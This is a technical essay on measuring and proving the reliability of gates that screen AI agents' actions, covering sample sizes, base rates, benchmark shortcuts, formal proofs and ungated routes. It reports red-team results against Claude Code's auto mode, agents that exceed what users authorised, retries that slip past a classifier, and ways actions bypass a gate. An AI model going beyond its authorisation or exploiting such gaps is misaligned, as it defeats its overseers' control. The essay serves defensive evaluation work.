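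Many gates receive inputs less often than flight controls do, so testers can cover years of use in much less time. Butler and Finelli allow for this difference. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs a second, so it has to be almost perfect on each one. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. At ten trials a second, the 30,000 clean trials needed for a failure rate of one in 10,000 take less than an hour. A rate of one in a billion needs three billion clean trials, which would take 35 days at 1,000 a second, or 95 years with a classifier that takes a second for each.

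Preparing the tests is therefore often a bigger obstacle than computing time. Somebody has to collect the forbidden requests, make sure they resemble real ones, and know the right answer to each.

### What prior evidence can add

These calculations use only the test results, but an engineer usually knows more about a gate. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to estimate how likely each miss rate is before the test, then update the estimate with the results. They help little when the engineer has no such knowledge. If every miss rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, then after n trials without a miss, the chance that the next n also have none is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half when n is large.

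Evidence about the code can help more. Suppose a proof and a careful review have made an engineer 90% confident that the gate never misses. The other 10% could belong to any miss rate above zero, and the engineer may have no idea which. Conservative Bayesian methods assume the least favourable possibility. For the claim "at most one miss in 10,000", this means that the whole 10% sits just above one in 10,000, where a fault is hardest to detect. After n clean trials, the remaining probability that the claim is false is:

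0.1 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9999^n)

This falls to 5% after about 7,500 trials, a quarter of the 30,000 needed without prior evidence. (The two 5% figures have slightly different meanings, but the comparison gives the right idea.)

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence. An engineer who starts at 50% needs about 29,400 trials, almost as many as with no prior evidence. One who starts at 95% needs none, so readers should ask where the 95% came from. That confidence has to cover the gate as deployed, including the facts it reads and the code that enforces its decisions. For most gates, nobody has a record of similar systems from which to calculate it.

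### When someone is looking for weaknesses

These estimates treat forbidden requests as arriving by chance. A person or program trying to get a forbidden action past the gate will look for requests that the gate misses and send more of them.

The early version of the refund gate, which allowed a refund of minus $300, illustrates this. The shop could sample 30,000 forbidden requests from ordinary customers, find no negative amounts, and conclude that the gate misses at most one in 10,000. But someone who discovers the fault can use it every time, so the same code has a miss rate of 100% for that person. A miss rate therefore depends on both the gate and the source of requests, and an evaluation has to specify both. If the source is a deliberate attacker, the evaluation has to specify how much the attacker knows, how many attempts are allowed and which tools are available.

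Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. The zero successes therefore don't show whether an attacker could succeed by working on the tested models directly.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, searched for weaknesses in auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier, Apollo tested it on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On these, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That total includes attacks Anthropic had used to strengthen the classifier, so the results on unseen attacks are better evidence of improvement.

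Attackers also improve while the gate stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that, with the models' safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra defeated a test network in every completed run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never defeated that network. A record of failed attacks should therefore include the date and the attacker, and the gate's owner should repeat the test when stronger models appear.

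### Gates that use a model's judgement

Sampling matters most for learned gates. When the refund gate allows $200 and blocks $201, a reader of the code can see that it will also block $300, because one comparison handles all three amounts. A neural network has no such comparison to read, so its decision on one command may be little help in predicting its decision on a similar one.

Compile checks and unit tests can still show that the application sends the right text to the model, reads the verdict correctly and refuses the action when the model times out. But these tests can pass with a dummy model that always answers "block" or always answers "allow", so passing them isn't evidence about the real model's judgement.

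A learned gate can also give different verdicts on the same input, so each case needs repeated tests to estimate how often the gate blocks it. If the gate blocks a dangerous action 90% of the time, and the verdicts are independent, an agent that tries the action up to three times gets it through about 27% of the time. Limits on retries reduce this risk. Auto mode, for example, stops the agent and escalates to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

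Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode. The intervals below follow from the sample sizes, as Anthropic gave only the rates.

| Test | Cases | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026: false blocks of employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| March 2026: misses of real "overeager" actions | 52 | 17% | 8% to 30% |
| March 2026: misses of synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
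| August 2026: misses of planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% | 9% to 13% |

An agent takes an overeager action when it goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish the job. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". It is the most relevant of the four because the actions came from real sessions, but it is also the least precise. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

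The classifier has a fast first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that reasons about the flagged ones. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune the first stage and to compare how much of the conversation to show the classifier, so the 17% may be somewhat too low. On its own, the first stage missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

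The August test compared auto mode with people on the same clearly dangerous commands, which should be easier to judge. The people caught only 13.6%, which is strong evidence that the classifier does better than a typical user clicking through prompts. The test doesn't update the 17% figure, because it used a different kind of case. Anthropic had also changed the classifier by then, for example by telling it whether a code repository is public, so the March figures are for an older version.

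BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test with a much worse result. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%. The test deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other, for example when the agent had to clean up old branches of code, so it measures performance on borderline cases. BestHub reports that the 128 scenarios came from only four tasks, so an interval that treats the 142 actions as independent would be too narrow. Auto mode also allows some actions, such as edits to project files, without consulting the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, and that it missed 64 of the 91 forbidden actions that did.

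The 17% and the 81% can both be right because they measure different things. A company whose agents often work near the limits of their permissions should expect a higher rate than Anthropic's, but the BestHub summary doesn't give enough detail to estimate how much higher.

### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

A gate can also score well on a benchmark because the unsafe cases share an incidental feature. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such features in three public datasets of recorded agent actions. They tried to predict which cases were unsafe using rules far too crude to assess safety.

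The crude rules did well on two datasets. In the first, which covers work on live servers, a rule based only on the average length of the agent's commands ranked a random attack above a random honest run 91% of the time, because the attacks used shorter commands. In the second, based on the AgentDojo benchmark, the rule recorded whether most calls to each tool were unsafe. It scored 0.901 on F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When the researchers tested the rule on a new subject area, the score fell to 0.495 because few of the tools there appeared in the other areas. A benchmark that uses the same tools in development and test cases could hide a similar weakness in a real gate.

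In the third dataset, 525 of the 731 actions are unsafe, so calling every action unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard, a learned gate, scores only 0.066 higher, at 0.902. The dataset also contains more steps from each harmful conversation (7.3 on average) than from each harmless one (1.65). When Demirkiran and Ernstberger gave every conversation equal weight, TS-Guard's F1 fell to 0.719, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on unsafe and safe actions, rose slightly from 0.754 to 0.776. F1 fell because unsafe actions now made up a smaller share of the total, not because the gate had become worse at telling unsafe actions from safe ones.

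A feature that predicts the labels may still have no influence on the gate. To test for influence, Demirkiran and Ernstberger took 64 recorded steps, half of them unsafe, and changed details in ways meant to leave the correct verdict the same. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the gate and had it judge each version three times, since its verdicts can vary. As a control, they also made a version that differed only in spacing.

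| Version of the 64 steps | Change in blocking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 73.4% |
| Different wording for the tag around outside text | −8.3 points | 81.8% |
| Meaningless codes instead of tool names | +11.5 points | 62.0% |

Changing the spacing lowered the blocking rate by 1.6 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the versions differed only in how many safe steps it blocked. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the gate, neither edit changed the blocking rate by more than about one point.

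The sample was small and not representative of the full dataset, and some extra caution is reasonable when a tool's name means nothing. But Haiku's measured accuracy changed by 20 points although the underlying actions stayed the same, so a difference of a few points between two gates on one benchmark is weak evidence that one is better. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend testing on whole subject areas not used in development and counting in the unit that the claim is about. For example, a claim about conversations needs a rate per conversation.

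### Why most blocks can be false

Even if a gate has low error rates, most of its blocks can be wrong. If a company's agents perform 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous, a gate with auto mode's March error rates (17% for misses and 0.4% for false blocks) would block about 8 dangerous actions and 400 safe ones a day.

| | Dangerous actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
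| Blocked | 8.3 | 400 |
| Allowed | 1.7 | 99,590 |

The gate blocks about 408 actions a day, and only 8 of those are dangerous, so 98% of its blocks are false. Most blocks are false because the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous, is only one in 10,000. If the base rate were one in 100, 68% of the same gate's blocks would be correct. At about one in 210, half of its blocks would be correct.

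Benchmarks usually contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they will be in use. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports that a set of general rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks and 36 of 123 harmless runs, so 97% of these flags were correct. If only one run in 100 were an attack, about 2% of flags would be correct. The authors consider the false-alarm rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to pick out runs for human review, but at that attack rate reviewers would still have to look at roughly 40 harmless runs for each attack flagged.

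A gate that is usually wrong when it blocks can still be worth having if a false block does little harm. In auto mode, a false block normally leads to one retry, and the agent often finds another way to do the task. The number of blocks is not a count of dangers averted. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But a false-block rate of 0.4% would give a session of 26 harmless actions a 10% chance of at least one block. Gusto would have to review a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were dangerous.

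## What a formal proof of a gate covers

A formal proof can support a claim about every request because it works from the gate's logic, while a test result supports a claim about requests like the ones someone tried. The proof is about a mathematical model of the gate, so it applies to the real gate only where the model matches it.

### A proof about the refund gate

A machine-checked proof needs a model, which describes the gate and its surroundings in a precise language, and a specification, which states what must be true. The proof shows that the specification holds for every input and state in the model, and a computer program checks each step.

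To prove that the refund gate respects the daily limit, the model needs one number, t, the customer's recorded refunds today. If the gate allows a refund of amount a, t becomes t + a. If it blocks the refund, t stays the same. The specification is t ≤ 500, and the proof goes by induction:

1. At the start of the day t = 0, which is below 500.
2. If the gate blocks a request, t doesn't change.
3. If the gate allows a request, the new total is at most 500, because the gate blocks every request for which t + a > 500.

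So t never exceeds 500, whatever amounts the agent requests and however many requests it makes.

The same theorem is true of the early version of the gate, which allowed a refund of minus $300. With that version, the shop paid out $800 while the recorded total was $500. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the recorded total stays within the limit, and the policy was meant to limit the money paid. This difference between what someone proved and what they wanted is called a specification gap.

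A better specification adds a second number, p, for the money paid out today, and requires p ≤ 500. The old gate fails this specification because it only compares t with the limit. The proof therefore also needs p ≤ t, but a refund of minus $300 makes t = −300 while p is still 0. The checker rejects the proof at that step, which shows the engineer what check is missing. Once the gate blocks amounts of zero or less, p and t are always equal and the proof succeeds. A failed proof can therefore reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for, provided that someone wrote the right specification.

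### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies are within reach of a mechanism that watches a single run of a system and stops it before a violation. Such a policy has to meet three conditions:

- Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
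- Every violation is visible after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens, such as a customer receiving more than $500 in a day. Agent gates usually refuse an action and let the agent continue instead of ending the run, but Schneider notes that this does not widen the range of enforceable policies.

"Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because no finite run can violate it. However long a customer has waited, the refund could still arrive. Although the gate can stop wrong payments, it can't make the agent issue a refund that is owed.

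The rule "the agent's messages reveal nothing about the customer's fraud score" is unenforceable for a different reason. Whether a message reveals the score depends on what the agent would have written if the score had been different, and the gate observes only what the agent actually wrote. The gate can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as allowing no messages to the customer once the agent has read the score. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages.

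A gate also can't enforce some safety properties, because it can't prevent the bad event. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule because it can't stop time from passing.

A gate that changes actions can enforce some policies that aren't safety properties. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) describes monitors that do this by replacing, suppressing or inserting actions. They are harder to combine than monitors that only stop violations, which enforce all their policies when they run together. The paper cites a proof that this fails for a broader class of policies, so a team that joins two separately proved gates that change actions may need a new proof for the pair.

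None of this covers judgements of meaning. Schneider's monitors apply tests that a computer can always evaluate on the step it observes, such as "the amount is above 200". "This message deceives the customer" isn't such a test, because nobody has a formula for deception, and the answer depends on what the agent knows and what the customer believes, neither of which is in the message. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) leaves truthfulness and deception out of its guarantee because judging them means interpreting the AI's output. A developer could have a classifier label each message and write a rule about the labels, but the theorem would then be that the gate blocks every message the classifier flags. The developer would still need sampling to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

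### An AI that may request anything

Moon and Varshney proved a theorem about the software through which an agent acts, without assuming anything about how the agent behaves. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and represented the AI as a function with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. The code specifies nothing else about the function, so the verifier has to establish safety for every possible action in every possible order. The proof therefore applies whether the AI is a well-trained model, a hostile one or a random number generator.

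The argument uses a simple, abstract description of the software's permitted behaviour and a concrete description of how the software works. In each, an action moves the system from one state to another and produces a boundary event, which represents the action's effect on the outside world. A refused action produces an event that represents no effect. The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on the state before, the action, the event and the state after.

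The concrete description refines the abstract one if three conditions hold:

- **R1.** Their starting states correspond.
- **R2.** Whenever they are in corresponding states and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract system can take a step with the same action, a corresponding event and a corresponding new state.
- **R3.** If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

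The theorem is that if the abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions, and the concrete system refines it, then every step of the concrete system satisfies the concrete policy. For any run of the concrete system, R1 gives a matching abstract starting point, and R2 extends it one step at a time into an abstract run with the same actions. That abstract run is safe by assumption, so by R3 the concrete run is safe too.

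The theorem applies to a real system only if every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the model as an event. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity. It is another name for complete mediation, and they assume it without proving it. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) bases different proofs on much the same assumption, that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it takes effect.

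Effect exclusivity belongs to the trusted base, along with the following:

- the concrete policy
- the definitions of which states and events correspond
- the code that turns the model's text into `Action` values
- Dafny's verifier and its compiler

The AI model is not on the list of things that must be trusted, but if the gate were a learned classifier, its judgement would be.

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents, with four kinds of action and three rules. The agent may read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny translated the verified program into Python. Because the theorem covers the state machine and not the running Python, the team also tested the Python with both permitted and forbidden actions. The Python program recorded only permitted events.

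They argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. That is true of the theorem, which already covers every sequence of actions. The argument is less reassuring about effect exclusivity because, although a sound boundary stays sound, a more capable model is more likely to find any existing gap.

The guarantee also depends on how narrowly each action is defined. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the proof can show that the agent ran only permitted commands, but not what those commands did. Moon and Varshney acknowledge this limit, and they have not yet tried the method on a framework with dozens of action types.

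### A safety condition about an empty list

Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for PocketFlow. This is less risky for the proofs, because Dafny checks them, than for the specifications, which no tool can compare with what people want. A model that sees the code may simply describe what the code does, and the code would then satisfy the specification whatever it did. To prevent this, Moon and Varshney hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property. They also put each specification through three quality checks before the final verification:

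1. The specification must parse and pass Dafny's type checker within 30 seconds.
2. A version of the proof with its substance removed must fail. If an empty proof succeeds, the theorem demands nothing.
3. A version of the proof with a plausible mistake, which a language model inserts, must also fail.

The team ran this process on two agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. All the specifications passed all three checks and Dafny accepted every final proof, but one safety condition was vacuous.

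The agent searches a collection of documents and may read only those on an approved list. The template for safety properties had no place to record documents, only a list of tool calls with the condition that every call must be to an approved tool. When the code was hidden, the model recorded document reads as tool calls, so the condition did limit what the agent could read. When the code was visible, the model distinguished document reads from tool calls and left the list empty. The condition is true of an empty list, so Dafny's proof was correct but placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

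The run with more information produced the worse specification. The quality checks missed the problem because they altered the part of the proof that links the two descriptions and didn't test each safety condition separately. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every condition applies to something in at least one reachable state. Their experiment had only four runs, so it can't show how common vacuous conditions are, but it shows that a specification can pass a "vacuity" check and still contain one.

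The refund gate could have the same problem. If an error in the model makes every customer unverified, the modelled gate blocks everything, and any statement about the refunds it allows is vacuously true. A simple safeguard is to prove a companion statement that the gate allows some refund, such as $50 to a verified customer with no refunds today. Each safety condition needs its own companion statement, since one condition can be vacuous while the others are not.

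### Proofs about inferred actions

Programming agents usually need a shell, where one command can start a script that does almost anything, so the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) presents a gate for these agents, built by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The gate runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. A policy written in Lean checks these actions. If the policy allows them all, Tether keeps the changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

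Each file is labeled Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, and a copy gets its source's label. In one example, an agent uploads a status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, and tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether blocks the second because the report's label has changed to Sensitive. Schneider showed that no monitor of single runs can exactly enforce a rule about information flow. The labels are a stricter substitute for such a rule.

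The policy the team used has 24 rules and many exceptions, too many for a reader to be confident about how they interact. The team therefore proved seven invariants, statements that stay true however long the agent runs. One is that Secret data never leaves the local machines. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator rights after seeing sensitive or untrusted data. The proofs cover every starting state and every sequence of allowed actions. A language model helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them.

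All seven proofs are about abstract actions. Nobody has proved that the translation from system calls to these actions is correct, and an exact translation is impossible in general. The system calls show that a script read file A and then wrote to file B, but not whether the data in B came from A. Tether assumes that it did, which sometimes causes a false block. Missing an action is more dangerous, because a copy of a Secret file could then keep a Public label and the gate could allow its upload, even though all seven theorems would still be true. Random testing and attack trials found faults in this unproved layer, and the team repaired them.

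### What the 344 blocked runs cover

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which some agents pursue a harmful side task alongside their ordinary work. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, which they tried both with its default rules and with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

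| Gate | Adversarial runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 344 runs include only the benchmark attacks in which every action ran in the foreground, Tether could record it, and the team had defined a translation for it. The team left out runs that it couldn't replay, as well as replayable runs that involved background processes, databases or attacks that depend on meaning, such as putting a malicious change into a file that the agent is allowed to edit.

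Of the remaining runs that the team could replay, 28.2% in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena needed a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make. These are shares of the remaining runs, not of all attacks, and the team gives no counts, so they can't be combined with the 344 to give an overall miss rate. A stricter policy that stops or queries all background processes and database connections would catch another 36.3% and 71.5% respectively, but an agent whose job involves a database could hardly work under it. If all these percentages have the same base, 35.5% of the remaining runs in the first benchmark and 6.4% in the second fall into neither group.

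The team also tuned the policy on the same benchmarks that produced the final score. A language model proposed a version, the team ran it on benchmark traces to see which rules needed work, and they repeated this until the policy kept its invariants without blocking too many harmless runs. They did set the labels for each task without using any information about the harmful side tasks. The runs aren't independent either, as the 199 adversarial runs in MonitoringBenchHonest share only four side tasks. The 0.87% upper limit that 344 clean trials would normally justify therefore doesn't apply here. The comparison with auto mode favours Tether, because nobody tuned auto mode on these traces or selected the runs to suit it.

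Of the 74 blocks counted as false, 57 were for actions that the policy forbids. In 50 of these, the agent edited a protected system file that its task hadn't mentioned, and in 7 it contacted an undeclared outside server. The other 17 came from the translation. A command that searches every file on the machine also opens the secret ones, and Tether treats the agent as having read them.

### Faults at the edges of older verified systems

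One way to verify working software is to prove theorems about a model of it and test whether the real program agrees with the model. Sistla and colleagues cite Cedar, the rule language in AgentCore, as an example. Its developers use differential testing, in which they send the same requests to the formal version and the faster production program, then automatically check the production program's answers against the formal version's. The theorems hold for every request to the formal version, but the evidence that the production program agrees covers only the requests tested.

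Another approach is to prove theorems about the code itself and state what they depend on. The operating-system kernel seL4 has such a proof. It excludes hardware faults, as Moon and Varshney note when they defend similar exclusions of their own. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) point out in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that a faulty C compiler could also undermine the verification, because the machine runs the compiler's output, not the source code.

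Csmith is a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. It found more than 325 bugs over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. Csmith found cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, but the bugs were in parts that the proof didn't cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attributes 11 of the 325 bugs to CompCert. Csmith found none in CompCert's middle stages, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. According to a passage from the Csmith paper quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), the early-2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six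 CPU-years of testing.

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code between the proved part and the network, disk or operating system | 11 | A server erased its old saved data before it had safely written the new version, so a crash in between lost both |
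| Tools that run the verification | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |

The specification bug in the table would matter to the refund shop. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. With refunds, the equivalent fault would pay a customer twice for one request. IronFleet's developers didn't regard this as a bug, because they thought the guarantee they had specified never included removing duplicates. That disagreement is a reason to state a guarantee in words that its users will understand the same way. The other specification bug was an assertion that repeated the condition of the `if` statement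 around it, so it could never fail.

The build-tool bug resembles the failure of the release gate that passed a version after some of its checks had failed to run. A second bug, a mismatch between software libraries, crashed the prover, and together the two bugs made the tool accept any program, including one that asserted something false. A team can guard against this by regularly giving its verifier a false statement and confirming that it reports a failure.

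The study is still strong evidence in favour of proof. The team spent more than eight months on it and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the servers reach agreement, but found none. In one year, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs across four mature systems without proofs. IronFleet had the fewest unproved components of the three verified systems, and the team found no bugs in its connecting code. A proved component can violate its proved property only if the code is wrong and an error in the specification or the verifier hides it, which is much less likely than a single mistake.

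One of the 11 bugs in the first row is a partial exception. A server crashed when another server had fallen far behind, because code that Verdi's tools had generated from a verified function ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's results, but the specification did not include memory use. The study covered only three research prototypes and concentrated on certain components, so it may underrepresent faults elsewhere.

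The bugs were in predictable places: the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools, which typically came to a few hundred lines. A testing kit that the team built for these parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Reviewers of a verified gate should probably spend most of their time on the equivalent parts, which are the specification, the code that supplies facts to the gate, and the code that carries out its decisions.

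### Two refunds at the same moment

The refund gate still has a fault that the proof at the start of this section doesn't rule out. Suppose a verified customer has received $350 today and has two conversations open with the shop's agent. Each conversation leads to a $150 refund request at the same moment, and a separate copy of the gate handles each request.

| Step | First request | Second request | Recorded total |
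|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads a total of $350 | | $350 |
| 2 | | Gate reads a total of $350 | $350 |
| 3 | $350 + $150 = $500, so `ALLOW` | | $350 |
| 4 | | $350 + $150 = $500, so `ALLOW` | $350 |
| 5 | Shop pays and records $150 | | $500 |
| 6 | | Shop pays and records $150 | $650 |

Each decision is correct for the total that the gate read, but the customer receives $650 in a day. The proof is still valid, but its model treats a refund as a single step in which the gate checks t and t becomes t + a. In the real shop, another refund can come between the check and the payment. The regression suite doesn't reveal the fault either, because it sends one request at a time.

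To bring the fault into the model, an engineer can split each refund into two steps, approval and payment, and let the steps of different refunds mix in any order. The old induction then fails. After step 4, t is 350 and the gate has approved another $300 that the ledger doesn't show. Let r be the total of refunds that the gate has approved but the shop hasn't yet recorded. The statement to maintain is now:

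t + r ≤ 500

The gate can keep t + r at or below 500 by checking that t + r + a is at most 500 and adding a to r in one indivisible operation. For the second request, the total would then be 350 + 150 + 150 = 650, so the gate would block it. Payment moves the amount from r to t, which leaves t + r unchanged. The new proof relies on the database's locking to make the operation indivisible, so that locking becomes part of the trusted base.

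Proofs often leave out simultaneous requests. Moon and Varshney list concurrency among the things their theorem doesn't cover, and none of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined was multithreaded, because multithreaded software is extremely difficult to verify. In Fonseca and colleagues' sample of 555 reported bugs from systems without proofs, only 24 came from multithreading, though people may under-report such bugs. In a gate that keeps a running total, these bugs deserve more attention than the low count alone would justify, because the fault appears whenever two requests arrive close enough together.

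## Checking that every action passes through the gate

Suppose the shop has fixed the faults with negative refunds and simultaneous requests, and the refund gate now enforces its policy on every request it receives. Six months later, the shop wants its agent to be able to apologise to customers with store credit, so an engineer adds a tool:

```
tools = {
    "refund":       gated(refund_gate, pay_refund),
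    "issue_credit": add_store_credit
}
```

Here `gated` is a wrapper that runs the gate and calls `pay_refund` only if the gate returns `ALLOW`. Nobody wrapped the new tool, so the agent can give $5,000 of credit to a customer who hasn't verified their identity.

Requests for credit never reach the gate, so evidence about how the gate handles requests doesn't cover them. Its code still compiles, its tests still pass, and the proof that a customer's refunds stay within $500 a day is still valid, because credit never enters the refund ledger. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) points out that even a default-deny rule doesn't apply to an action that bypasses the gate, because the gate makes no decision about it. Moon and Varshney's proof likewise assumes, without proving, that every effect passes through the gate.

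Calling `refund_gate` from the new tool would fix only part of the problem. The gate adds up refunds, so if the shop records credits in another database, a customer could receive $500 in refunds and another $500 in credit in a day. The policy also mentions only refunds, so someone has to decide whether its limits include credit.

### How routes open after testing

Adding a new tool is the most visible way to create a route around the gate. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists others that a gate must cover, including retries, a second set of credentials, shell commands and background workers. In the shop, a nightly job might resend failed payments directly to the payment system because the gate approved them the day before. A customer could then receive the $200 refund approved yesterday on top of $500 in new refunds.

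Plug-ins can add tools under names that the existing rules don't match. In Claude Code, a user can attach a check to every tool from a server named `db`. If a plug-in supplies that server, the plug-in's name becomes part of each tool's name. According to Anthropic's documentation, a check written for the plain server name then never runs, although it is still in the settings and looks correct.

Changing a mode or setting can also move an action to a different check. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code's actions in the Chrome browser now always go through its own permission checks. Previously, if a user had disabled telemetry (the reporting of usage data), the Chrome extension's prompts applied instead. Those sessions still had a check, but tests of Claude Code's permission system could not show whether that check worked.

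Removing a tool from the list that the agent sees does not by itself stop the agent from calling it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that a hidden tool the agent can still call needs a check like any other.

### What 157 agent projects test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 GitHub stars in May 2026. Reviewers read the documentation, code, configuration and tests. For each project, they recorded the ways the agent could act, the safeguards on those actions, the tests, and the paths by which a model's decision could lead to a sensitive action. They had to support every label with something in the repository. Automated searches and language models helped find candidates, which people then checked. The team did not measure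 how often two reviewers agreed.

| Kind of test | Projects |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) |

In 152 projects (96.8%), the agent had overlapping routes to similar powers, so a control on one route might not cover another. Any agent with both a file editor and a shell has two ways to change a file, so this figure is less alarming than it looks. It matters more that in 123 projects (78.3%), an action that the software checks in interactive use could also be reachable through another mode, such as an automatic mode or a programming interface.

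Dai and colleagues stress that they recorded visible practices and did not confirm any vulnerabilities. A project may have controls on its servers that the repository doesn't show, and a sandbox in the repository may not work. We can't tell from the study how many of these agents have an ungated route, but it does show that few projects publish tests for the attacks that would exploit such a route.

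Its main recommendation is to define controls by what they protect instead of by interface. For the shop, this means one limit on everything of value that a customer receives, whichever tool or job provides it.

### A bank gate that covered only deposits

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (2026) describes a demonstration agent for bank customer support with the same defect as `issue_credit`. The bank required verified authorization before the agent read or changed the data of customers in a sensitive category, such as VIPs. A gate on the server enforced this correctly for deposit accounts. It had tests and automatically covered each new VIP deposit account. But the services for loans, brokerage and client records, which shipped later, never called the gate.

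More tests of the deposit gate would not have revealed this. Microsoft found the defect with ASSERT, a tool that generates test conversations from a written requirement. The requirement named no product, so the conversations covered all four services. ASSERT ran them through the whole agent and recorded each tool call. Microsoft then fixed a set of 72 prompts and tried three versions of the agent on them:

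| Version | Forbidden behaviour | Failures on permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8% | 0% |
| Stricter prompt | 6% | 0% |
| One rule shared by all services | 0% | 0% |

The stricter prompt improved the result by only about two prompts out of 72, which could easily be chance. The shared rule's result was zero, but the upper limit on the true rate would still be 4.1% even if the prompts were a random sample of real requests, which they are not. Microsoft says the cases are synthetic and do not show "production prevalence or an industry benchmark".

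The design of the shared rule is better evidence than the zero, because the rule checks the risk category in each record, whichever service the record came from. The rule runs in Agent Control Specification, Microsoft's open standard for placing checks at eight points in an agent's work, including before and after each tool call. But the application still has to call the check at those points.

The rule could also miss unauthorized reads in a future service. Microsoft's published code checks a read only if the tool is on a list, and it treats a record with no risk category as "standard". If a new team forgets to list its tool, or its records lack a risk category, the agent can read a VIP's data without authorization. Treating a missing category as "restricted" would be safer, because the omission would then cause false blocks instead of letting unauthorized reads through.

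### Listing every effect

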